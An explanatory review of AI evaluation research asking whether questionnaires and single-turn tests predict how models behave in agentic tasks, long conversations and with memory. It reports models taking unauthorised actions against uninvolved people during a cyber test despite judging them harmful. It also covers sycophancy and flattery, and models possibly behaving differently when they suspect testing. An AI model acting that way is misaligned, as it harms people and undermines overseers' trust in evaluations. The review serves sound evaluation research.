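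Jung and colleagues compared their questionnaires with ordinary tasks in 16 of the models they tested, and found something worse than no relationship. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted stereotyped words of the sort that affect hiring. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to pairs of users who differed only in race. For morality, the models gave advice on realistic dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged which values the advice supported.

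The rank correlations between questionnaire and task were negative or weakly positive. For sexism and racism, the models that showed the most bias in the task tended to get the best questionnaire scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, had a low sexism score but often used words like "warm" and "generous" in its letters for women. Within a model family, larger models tended to get less racist scores on the questionnaire but to show more racial bias in their housing recommendations.

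Jung and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that a blunt question, such as whether women are too easily offended, triggers safety training that a request for a reference letter does not. If so, improving a model's answers to blunt questions could make the questionnaire less informative without changing the letters.

Sexism and racism scores from the questionnaires correlated at 0.47, much as theory and studies of people would predict. Researchers often treat this kind of correlation as a sign that a test works, but here it did not help predict behaviour.

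These results are stronger evidence against trusting the questionnaires than for any particular negative relationship. With 16 models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.5 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Jung and colleagues also paired each questionnaire with only one task. In people, sexist attitudes are associated with harsher judgements of female job applicants, but whether a language model agrees that women seek power over men may be unrelated to whether it calls a candidate warm.

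Contreras tried to remove that last problem by writing items about things language models actually do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. The 25 models' answers grouped into five traits. The models then replied to 20 everyday requests, and 151 people rated a sample of the replies for the same traits. The models' self-reports and the human ratings had an average correlation of only 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). Disagreement among the raters would by itself have limited the correlations to between 0.55 and 0.78, still far above 0.09.

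Verbosity was the partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, though with 25 models even this could be due to chance. People agreed with each other most reliably about how guarded a model was, but the correlation between their ratings and the models' self-descriptions on this trait was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

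Contreras also had three language models rate the replies. On responsiveness, a trait close to general helpfulness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the models' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's. The evidence for this difference is a single test with a p-value of 0.04, so it may not hold up. If it does, a researcher who checked self-reports only against AI graders could conclude that they predict behaviour when people's ratings would not support that. The researcher with the health assistant should ask clinicians to grade at least some of the advice.

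### Predicting where one model will fail

The results look better when the questions are specific. Even in people, broad personality traits predict particular actions poorly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the Big Five, the standard personality questionnaire, with questions about a specific behaviour, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a card game. The study tested 11 models on four tasks, varying the settings and questions to create 54 conditions for each model. It then measured whether each model acted more in line with an intention in the conditions where it stated that intention more strongly.

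When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour across three of the tasks, which is within the usual range for people. Big Five scores had almost no relationship with behaviour. But users don't give a product a questionnaire before asking for help, so the correlations between separate conversations matter more for deployment.

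| Task | Questions and task in one conversation | In separate conversations | Consistency of the behaviour between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation between the models' self-descriptions and their behaviour mostly held for honesty but disappeared for sycophancy. The last column helps to explain why. The models described their sycophancy fairly consistently whether or not the task followed, but their behaviour in the task changed completely once the questions were no longer in the conversation. Much of the original correlation seems to have arisen because the questions influenced the behaviour. The researcher should therefore ask for the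 urgency rating and the advice in separate conversations. In a single conversation, the two might agree only because the model could see its own rating.

The implicit-bias correlations were stable, but a model gave more stereotyped answers in conditions where it stated a stronger intention to avoid bias. Taking the stated intention at face value would therefore lead to the wrong prediction, though someone who had already measured this relationship could use it to predict the model's answers.

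The averages also hide large differences between models. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations. Qwen 235B was one of the most consistent models within a conversation, but its correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14 across separate ones. Giving the models characters to play made their self-reports more stable but did not restore the link with behaviour in any of them, so a company can't assume that a product with a carefully written persona will act the way it talks.

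A correlation like the one for honesty could still come from general knowledge about AI systems. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) cite five earlier studies in which stated preferences or values did predict behaviour in specific settings, but argue that such research lacks a baseline that predicts behaviour without consulting the model. They supplied one, using nine tests of behaviours such as sycophancy, cheating on tasks and lying under pressure. The comparison had 12 entries, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 with and without extended reasoning. Each model predicted how often it would misbehave in different situations. In the sycophancy test, for example, it estimated how often it would abandon a correct answer in each school or university subject when a user objected.

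| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| The model's prediction about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its prediction about AI agents in general, with the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, with the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

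The models could predict to some extent which situations cause trouble for AI systems, but they had little or no special ability to predict their own behaviour. They also gave lower estimates of harmful behaviour when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. To find out where a new model will fail, a researcher would usually do better to look at where other models failed on the same items than to ask the new model.

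That shortcut relies on other models' average behaviour, so it can't reveal what is unusual about this one, which a company choosing between models needs to know. Model-specific differences accounted for almost none of the variation in a test of general knowledge, but for nearly all of it in some tests where an agent had to follow a company's policies.

Blandfort and Pawar also tried observing behaviour instead of asking about it, which is closer to what the tone probe does. They generated new scenarios resembling those in each test, measured what the model did in them, and used the results to predict its behaviour in the original test. The average correlation was only 0.14, and giving the scenario-writing software the exact test questions didn't improve it. So even a behavioural test on apparently similar material can predict poorly, though hand-written scenarios might do better.

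Blandfort and Pawar found one clear success, for agentic misalignment (harmful actions by a model working on its own), where behaviour in the generated scenarios correlated at 0.56 with behaviour in the original test. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' propensity estimates also transferred between tests, predicting behaviour on held-back tasks. Both studies measured what models did, not what they said they would do, but the poor results for Blandfort and Pawar's other scenarios show that measuring behaviour isn't enough for results to transfer.

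### From questionnaires to agents

An agent is a language model inside a scaffold that lets it use tools and act over many steps. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that a model's answers to described scenarios are unlikely to represent how such an agent behaves. They criticise the common practice of describing a moral situation to a model, asking what it would do, and treating the answer as a measure of its safety. This practice works only if the answers carry over from the model alone to the model inside a scaffold, and from the described situations to the many real ones it will meet.

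In one example, a questionnaire tells a model that it works at an AI company and has found an email announcing its replacement tomorrow. The questionnaire says the model could secretly copy itself and asks whether it will. A real agent in that position would receive lunch plans, a fire-safety policy, file listings and a cheerful email about an upgrade. It would have to work out that the upgrade meant its own replacement, and nobody would suggest that it could copy itself.

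An agent receives different inputs from a model answering a questionnaire. Its possible actions also differ, because it combines small steps such as opening a file or running a command. It gets feedback after every step and can change its plan, while a questionnaire usually ends after one answer. The scaffold also affects how the model processes the task by prompting it to plan and storing information for later.

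Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite some strong evidence for this argument. In some research, models refused harmful requests in a chat but often carried out the same requests as agents. In another study, standard training with human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Their example of a scaffold that raised success on an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74% is less relevant, because it concerns what a model can do and their argument is about what it tends to do.

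The argument also shows that the two settings differ, but not how much the differences matter. A questionnaire could look nothing like an agent's work and still rank models or situations correctly, if the same tendency affected both the answers and the work. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that their case is preliminary and that the question is empirical.

Kocielnik and colleagues' positive results show that what a model says about itself sometimes predicts what it does. On the honesty task, the correlation between the two was 0.53 even when they were measured in separate conversations, which is too large to dismiss. But no other task showed a substantial positive correlation across separate conversations, and a minority of models accounted for much of the effect. More importantly, all four tasks were short text exercises with no tools or scaffold, so they don't test whether the results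 carry over from a model to an agent.

Blandfort and Pawar's study includes three agentic tests, in which models' predictions of their own behaviour from a description had correlations of 0.01, 0.08 and 0.19 with their actual behaviour. Access to the test items raised the first two only to 0.11 and 0.22. Models saw only the opening state of each task, which would make a long interaction hard for anyone to forecast, but a person using a questionnaire to judge an agent has the same problem. On current evidence, questionnaire answers are a poor basis for predicting what an agent will do, unless someone has already shown that they work for the behaviour in question.

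A serious incident in 2026 showed how much a model's actions can differ from its judgement. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model took unauthorised actions against real people who had nothing to do with the test. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), this caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs. The model had internet access, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off, so that figure does not estimate how often users of an ordinary product would see such behaviour.

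Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, later recreated the situation in a simulation. When they asked Mythos 5 about the act separately, it often judged that going ahead would harm a real person, and it gave that answer more often when it had more evidence that the target was real and uninvolved. But it went ahead just as often however much evidence it had, so a questionnaire would have recorded a steady improvement in judgement that did not carry over to its behaviour.

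Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they couldn't test this because they lacked detailed information about the training. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young had predicted this kind of failure in March 2026, arguing that most safety training resembles a questionnaire more than an agent's work.

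Mythos 5 was an extreme case, but six of the seven models in this part of the investigation frequently went ahead despite saying, when asked, that the act would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the target was a real person, they found clear evidence of a gap between what a model said and what it did in just three models. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 did much better, but the researchers think this may be partly because it more often suspected that it was being tested.

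## Testing whether a result holds over a longer conversation

Most of the chat tests described so far end after one reply, so they can't detect a model that gets worse as a conversation goes on. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but give a response that violates its safeguards after many more messages.

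The researcher with the health assistant therefore needs to know whether her results still hold twenty messages into a conversation. She can't find out just by counting how many long conversations contain a failure, because that count rises with length even if the model's behaviour never changes.

### More replies or worse replies

Even if a model's failure rate stays constant, a longer conversation is more likely to contain a failure. If each reply fails independently 1.4% of the time, 1 − 0.986²⁰ = 24.6% of 20-reply conversations contain at least one failure, although the twentieth reply is no more likely to fail than the first. The model's behaviour may also change as earlier turns accumulate. The table compares two invented models. The steady model fails on 1.4% of replies throughout. The drifting model's failure rate starts at 0.133% and rises by 0.133 percentage points with each reply.

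| | Failure rate at reply 1 | At reply 10 | At reply 20 | Conversations with a failure by reply 10 | By reply 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady model | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 13.2% | 24.6% |
| Drifting model | 0.13% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 7.1% | 24.6% |

In a single-turn test, the drifting model would fail about a tenth as often as the steady model. In a test of 20-reply conversations, the two would fail equally often, and by 40 replies the drifting model would have failed in 67% of conversations, against 43% for the steady model. Starting a new chat for every question would cut the drifting model's chance of a failure over 20 questions from 24.6% to 2.6%, but it would not help users of the steady model.

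The researcher can tell a steady model from a drifting one by plotting the share of replies that fail at each position in the conversation. The line will be roughly flat for the steady model and rise for the drifting one. Plotting the share of conversations with any failure so far wouldn't separate them, because that share rises for both. She doesn't need an enormous sample if she pools neighbouring replies. In 200 conversations of 20 replies each, she would expect 14 failures in the first five replies and 14 in the last five from the steady model, but 4 and 24 from the drifting one.

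If failures in records of real use become more common at later replies, the length of the conversation may not be the cause. Conversations that reach a twentieth reply differ from those that end after two, perhaps because frightened people keep writing. A researcher can deal with that by plotting only the conversations that reach the twentieth reply. But users also change what they ask as they go on, and some mention a worrying symptom only at the end. To rule that out, she has to send the model the same message early and late in a conversation.

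### Asking the same question with and without a history

*FairMT-Bench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested six models, all now long out of date, for social bias. It used five-message conversations designed to draw out stereotypes or abuse, and compared the models' replies to the last message with and without the earlier ones. Five of the six models gave biased replies more often when the earlier messages were included. For stereotypes, the difference was typically 5 to 10 percentage points. Google's Gemma 7B was the exception, mainly because the earlier messages sharply reduced its bias on one task, where the early questions get the model used to a fixed answer format.

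The history mattered most in tasks where the last message depends on earlier ones. In one of these, the user might mention Muslims and, some turns later, ask whether "they" are more likely to be terrorists. Sent alone, that question doesn't refer to any group, so a biased answer is hardly possible. Much of the increase on this task may therefore come from the history showing who "they" are, rather than from the model becoming less resistant to bias over five turns. Users could still encounter this failure, since people use pronouns all the time, and a single-turn test would miss it. On three of the six tasks, the history made little difference or slightly reduced bias.

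Fan and colleagues also found that bias generally rose from one turn to the next and jumped at the last turn. But several of their scripts build up to the most pointed request, which partly explains the increase.

Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, controlled the last message more tightly. They took 999 factual yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, a standard test set, and asked each one either immediately or as the last of 6, 11, 16 or 21 turns. Each question made sense on its own, and the model could answer "I don't know". They filled the earlier turns with empty confirmations, discussion of related topics, discussion of made-up things with similar names, or discussion of those made-up things with a push towards the wrong answer.

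Longer conversations mostly didn't make the models' answers worse, and often made them better. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, gave more correct answers relative to wrong ones as conversations grew longer, whatever the earlier turns contained. An older 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model got only 14% right when asked immediately, but did much better after a series of empty confirmations.

Qwen2.5 7B scored highest without a conversation history, at 72%, but it was the only model whose accuracy fell as the misleading conversations got longer. Although the fall was small, the model also said "I don't know" less often as these conversations went on, so more of its mistakes were definite answers. Its score on single questions didn't predict this. Neergaard and colleagues tested three small models on factual questions, so their results don't show what happens to safety behaviour in a current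 chatbot. They are evidence against the idea that length alone makes models worse, because the content of the earlier turns made so much difference.

### Late failures without a rising failure rate

*DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) examined bias turn by turn in unscripted conversations. A language model played the user, with instructions to explore a stereotype without stating it outright. It wrote each new message after reading the tested model's previous reply. The study tested six models, most of them small, on 240 stereotypes.

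Extending the conversations from five turns to ten raised the share with at least one biased reply by 8 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. A five-turn test would have passed these additional conversations. But the share of biased replies at each turn fluctuated without rising steadily, which looks much more like a model with a steady rate of bias than one that drifts towards bias as the conversation goes on.

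In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 8B, the number of replies alone could explain most or all of the apparent increase in bias over a longer conversation. Gemma gave biased answers to 3.3% of direct single questions. At that rate, five independent replies would include at least one biased reply in 15.6% of conversations. The actual figure after five turns was 16% or 24%, depending on the simulator's instructions. For Qwen, the same calculation predicts 50%, and the actual figures were 15% and 22%. The comparison is rough because the single questions were blunter than the simulator's, but it weakens the conclusion of Hida and colleagues that single-turn tests can underestimate bias.

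The later turns added even fewer failures than a constant independent rate would. Based on the first five turns, the share of Gemma's conversations containing a failure should have risen another 14 to 18 points by turn ten, but it rose 9.6. Some stereotypes probably draw biased replies more easily than others, so the conversations without a failure after five turns are mostly about stereotypes less likely to cause one. For the same reason, treating replies as independent will often overestimate how many long conversations contain a failure.

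In 5% to 10% of all conversations, depending on the model, bias came back after an unbiased reply.

### Tests of conversations about self-harm

In December 2025 Anthropic published the share of appropriate responses in three kinds of test on suicide and self-harm. The first used single messages that involved clear risk, and the second used whole simulated conversations. For the third, Anthropic had newer models continue real conversations from the middle. Users, most of them in some distress, had shared these conversations through the feedback button.

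| | Single messages | Simulated conversations | Continued real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |

A company that compared these models only on single messages would have missed most of the difference between them. On single messages, Opus 4.1 failed twice as often as Opus 4.5, but both rarely failed. Opus 4.1 failed three times as often as Opus 4.5 in the simulated conversations and seven times as often in the continued ones. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were level on single messages but 18 points apart in the continued conversations.

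The columns contain different test items, so the differences across a row don't show that long conversations made each model worse. The simulated conversations also require more of the model, such as asking clarifying questions and offering resources without being overbearing. And Opus 4.5 did better on the continuations, which Anthropic calls the harder test, than on the simulated conversations. That would be odd if longer histories simply made models worse.

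Longer conversations give a model more chances to fail, which could also explain much of the drop between the first two columns. If each simulated conversation had 15 replies, and each reply failed independently at the single-message rate, 19% of Opus 4.5's conversations and 35% of Opus 4.1's would contain a failure. The actual figures were 14% and 44%, and samples this small could easily differ from the expected figures by that much.

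Opus 4.1 failed on 64% of the continuations, even though the earlier replies came from older Claude models and didn't count against it. Anthropic's explanation is that a model reads the earlier replies as its own and tries to stay consistent with them. The older models had sometimes handled the conversations badly, so the test measures recovery from a bad start, not how often a new conversation goes wrong. Anthropic's explanation would be more convincing if Opus 4.1 had also been given the same final messages without the history. If it had responded well to them, that would clearly show that the history caused the failures.

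The conversation scores are uncertain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, gives it 99.75% on single messages and 82%, plus or minus 11 points, in simulated conversations. Opus 4.5 scored 86%, plus or minus 10, so the card rightly treats the two conversation scores as equal. One would expect margins that wide from about 50 conversations. Anthropic ran every test case ten times with variations, so there may have been only about five different cases.

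Anthropic also originally reported Opus 4.5's continuation score as 70%, then corrected it to 91% after finding that the 70% came from an earlier version of the model. The scores of these two versions differed by more than the scores of Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 did.

Scores from different system cards shouldn't go into one ranking, because changing the grader can affect a score as much as changing the model. *Section 8*, part of an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model 94% in simulated conversations about self-harm. It gives Opus 4.6 64%, which is 18 points lower than in Opus 4.6's own card. Anthropic had updated its graders to check whether the model referred people to crisis services and was clear about the role of an AI, which probably explains most of the drop.

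Anthropic's system cards from later in 2026 give further reason not to infer multi-turn results from single-message results, or the reverse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, reports that Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful requests of all kinds somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns. Anthropic also reported that Claude Opus 5, released in July, behaved similarly to Opus 4.8 in multi-turn conversations.

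In both cases, the safety instructions in the system prompt on Anthropic's website improved results in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some ways at discussing suicide and self-harm, and dealt with most of this by updating the system prompt. The December 2025 figures come from tests without a system prompt, so they may well understate how well the product behaved.

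OpenAI's reports of progress since its August 2025 statement are harder to interpret. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, OpenAI rated an updated GPT-5 at over 95% reliability in longer, more challenging conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI announced in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. A rate that rises by half can't have started above 67%, so the 50% improvement can't have started from the earlier 95%. OpenAI had designed the tests to be difficult, and without the starting rates the percentages don't show how often long conversations still go wrong.

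### Whether the same models come out on top

Single-turn tests could still rank models correctly even if failure rates change over a conversation. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on 715 single messages and 100 scripted four-message conversations, all about invented situations involving Chinese teenagers. A grader scored the replies from −2 (clearly helps the teenager do something dangerous) to +2 (safe and helpful).

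The models' average scores on single messages and on conversations had a rank correlation of 0.73, but some models' ranks changed a lot. GLM-4-32B rose from sixth on single messages to first on conversations, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth.

Some of the conversations show why the rankings might differ. In one, a teenager admits to borrowing from a classmate and secretly using the family's money, then says in the next and last message that they want to send a livestreamer more gifts to win back a place on a leaderboard. Read alone, the last message seems to describe a slightly unwise use of pocket money. A model has to connect the two messages to respond well, and a test of single messages doesn't measure whether it can.

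*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found almost the same correlation using messages from real users. It tested whether models flatter people, claim human feelings, present themselves as a substitute for friends, or break other rules meant to prevent unhealthy attachment. The single-turn part has 969 opening messages, about a third taken directly from WildChat and the rest rewritten from real ones. The multi-turn part has 229 real WildChat conversations of two to five turns. At each turn, the tested model received the real conversation up to that point and wrote its own reply.

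Across 15 models, the two rankings correlated at 0.73. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra came first and second in both, but Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 fell from fifth and sixth place to 11th and 14th, mainly because they flattered users and imitated human speech far more in the later turns. Opus 5.5 mostly closed this gap.

Huang and colleagues report higher violation rates in conversations than in opening turns, but this isn't evidence that the models got worse as the conversations went on. Grok 4.7 broke 13.8% of the rules it was checked on in opening turns and 20.1% in conversations, where a rule counted as broken if any reply broke it. If each reply independently had a 13.8% chance of breaking a given rule, at least one of two replies would break it 25.7% of the time. The conversations are also unusual because the researchers chose ones in which ChatGPT had started well and gone wrong later.

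With a correlation of 0.73, a single-turn test would identify the better of two randomly chosen models roughly three times in four. This is much better than guessing, and much better than the questionnaires did at predicting behaviour in realistic tasks, but it isn't reliable enough on its own for a company choosing between two close competitors. Because the studies covered only 13 and 15 models, the true correlations could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. In each study, the same grader marked both parts, so any preference it had for a particular model's style would raise the correlation. The two parts also used different items, which would lower it.

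### Scripts, simulated users and recorded conversations

In a scripted multi-turn test, every model receives the same user messages, so differences between models can't come from what the user wrote. A script is also the easiest way to put the same message at several points in a conversation. But a scripted user can't react to the model's replies, so if the model asks how long the user's pain has lasted, the next message may ignore the question.

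Hida and colleagues had a model rate the coherence of whole conversations from 1 to 5. Their simulated conversations averaged between 4.6 and 5.0, depending on the model, and the *FairMT-Bench* scripts averaged between 3.0 and 3.5. The scripts also provoked far more refusals. Llama 3.1 8B refused at least once in 63% of the scripted conversations and in 1% of the simulated ones. A separate safety filter that the researchers added blocked most of the scripted conversations by the fifth turn, so a product with such a filter might never produce many of the biased replies found in those conversations. The two sets of conversations differ in other ways too, so these gaps aren't due to scripting alone.

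A simulated user can answer questions and change tactics. In Anthropic's tests, experts specify the user's aims, tactics and details such as persona and tone, and a Claude model writes the messages. Each tested model then has a slightly different conversation. A model that gives a good second reply may get an easier third message. This is realistic, but it makes it harder to tell where two models diverged.

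A single score for the whole conversation can also make it hard to see where the model failed. Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.5 on biology, often because it gave helpful details before the user's intentions became clear. That is a multi-turn failure, but the length of the conversation didn't cause it. Whether these results apply to real use also depends on how closely the simulated users resemble real ones.

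Researchers can avoid inventing users by continuing recorded conversations. They take a conversation prefix, the part of a recorded conversation up to and including a chosen user message, and have the new model write the next reply. The user's messages are real, but another model wrote the earlier replies. With the new model, the conversation might never have reached that point, or might have gone somewhere worse. OpenAI found that simulating extra turns did little to improve its forecasts of failure rates, which gives some support to tests that stop after one new reply.

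Continuations can also give a very different impression from simulated conversations. When Anthropic tested models with simulated users, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 all scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than Opus 4.1. But when the same three models continued older conversations, they corrected course appropriately in only 10%, 16.5% and 37% of cases respectively.

Anthropic attributes Haiku's lead to training that emphasised pushing back, sometimes more than users liked. The low percentages are hard to interpret because Anthropic hadn't selected conversations in which the earlier replies were bad, so some may have needed little correction. Still, a model that is good at avoiding sycophancy can evidently be poor at correcting course once a conversation has become sycophantic.

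For the health assistant, a script is the best place to start, because the researcher already has pairs of messages that differ only in tone. She can send each pair at the beginning of a conversation and again after twenty messages of meal planning. Suppose the assistant gives these results:

| | Missed advice, first message | Missed advice, after 20 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 4% | 9% |
| Frightened | 2% | 7% |

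The effect of tone is 2 percentage points in both positions, so her original finding holds over the longer conversation. But the failure rate rises late in the conversation, and an estimate for calm users based on single messages would be less than half the later rate. She would then need to repeat the test with twenty messages about something else, since the talk of food, rather than the number of messages, might have caused the rise.

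## Testing with memory, repeated use and real user histories

Someone who uses the health assistant for three months has many conversations with it, and each can affect the next. The product may store facts about her or condense them into a profile that is added to every new chat. She may start to routinely ask the assistant before she calls her doctor. Her beliefs and mood may also change, partly because of what the assistant has told her. A test that starts from an empty context includes neither stored facts nor a user whom the assistant has already influenced, even if it tracks a conversation turn by turn.

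Stored memory could even reverse the tone effect. Suppose the assistant's profile of one user records three panicked messages about chest pain that turned out to be heartburn. The assistant might discount her fourth frightened message, which would make a calm tone safer for her. The researcher's pairs of messages can't show this because they don't include a user profile.

The same failure rate can do more harm as users get used to an assistant and check its advice less often. Suppose an assistant wrongly tells 1% of users with urgent symptoms to wait. If half of new users check the advice with someone who corrects the mistake, 0.5% are left with bad advice. After months of sound answers, perhaps only one in ten still checks, and the figure rises to 0.9%.

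Sustained use can also change what people write. A user the assistant has often reassured may describe a worsening symptom more calmly, and calm messages get less urgent advice. In the probe, the researcher writes both messages, so earlier replies can't affect their tone.

Some behaviour never appears in a single reply. The design rules behind *EUDAIMONIA* include supporting users' own time limits and avoiding excessive notifications, but Huang and colleagues left these rules out of the benchmark because they concern long-term use or the whole product.

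### Real histories and memory profiles

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied how real user histories affect a model's answers in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They asked 38 students at US colleges to use a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask a language model. Over two weeks the students sent an average of 90 messages each, on ten different days. Their histories averaged about 34,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

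The researchers then asked five models, none of them still current, ten personal-advice questions. They adapted the questions from Reddit posts whose readers had decided the writer was in the wrong, and each question ended with some version of "Was I wrong?". A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's real conversations as context, and with a memory profile extracted from those conversations.

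| | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with real conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no clear change |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

A company that tested these models with an empty context would have picked Gemini 2.5 Pro. But adding the estimated change to its starting rate gives Gemini about 75% with a memory profile, worse than every other model except GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1, which came third with an empty context, would come first with a memory profile.

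Jain and colleagues also tested unrelated conversations of the same length, with nothing about the student in them. These raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama, 9 in Gemini and 5 in GPT 4.1 Mini. The extra text alone could therefore explain part of the effect of a real history, and most of it for Gemini and GPT 4.1 Mini. The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions may matter more than the history itself. Giving a model the wrong student's profile with the same instruction would help to settle this.

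A second test measured whether models' explanations of political topics leaned towards the student's views. For the two models in this test, a real history made no clear difference on average. But when a model could accurately infer a student's politics from the history, its explanations moved towards those views by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. A test history that reveals nothing about the user's politics can't produce this kind of sycophancy, however long it is.

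The study is good evidence that a score from testing with an empty context can mislead, but the effect sizes may not apply to any particular product. Companies don't offer their chatbots' memory features through the API, so Jain and colleagues had to build profiles with a simple method instead. GPT 4.1 Mini wrote the chatbot's side of every history. The Llama figures are the least reliable, because that model produced gibberish with 38% of the real histories, which the researchers had to exclude.

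### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI missed a large rise in sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, even though it had much richer evidence than an empty-context probe provides. It completed the release on Friday, April 25, 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version.

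OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) gives more detail. The GPT‑4o update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

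Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, which use prepared material and no live users, generally looked good. An A/B test, which gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions with everyone else's, also looked good. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had people researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of the tests in its release process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

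The A/B test was the most realistic check because it involved real users in the real product. It failed to catch the sycophancy because it measured whether people liked the model, and sycophancy can make people like a model more. The test also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback OpenAI had just added to the training, so it was hardly an independent check.

Later experiments suggest this was not bad luck. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of GPT-4o. Most (54.6%) wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

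A simple sycophancy probe, run on the old and new versions, would probably have shown that sycophancy was rising, since the change was large enough to become obvious within days. Knowing the direction of the change, even without its size, might have been enough to delay the release. However, a probe that tested only whether the model gave in on factual questions could have missed that it also encouraged users' anger and impulsive decisions.

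Even a broader probe couldn't have predicted how often the update would endorse a bad decision or how many people would act on the advice. One unknown was the effect of memory. OpenAI found that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

Afterwards OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to let behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a release even when the A/B results look good. It planned to offer volunteers an early trial, give more weight to hands-on testing, and use feedback that puts more emphasis on users' long-term satisfaction.

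### Trials that last several weeks

Researchers have to follow people over time to learn how repeated use affects them. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

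In the study's best-known result, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the study lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so this is only a correlation. They adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but a breakup in the second week, for example, might have made someone lonelier and led them to talk to ChatGPT more.

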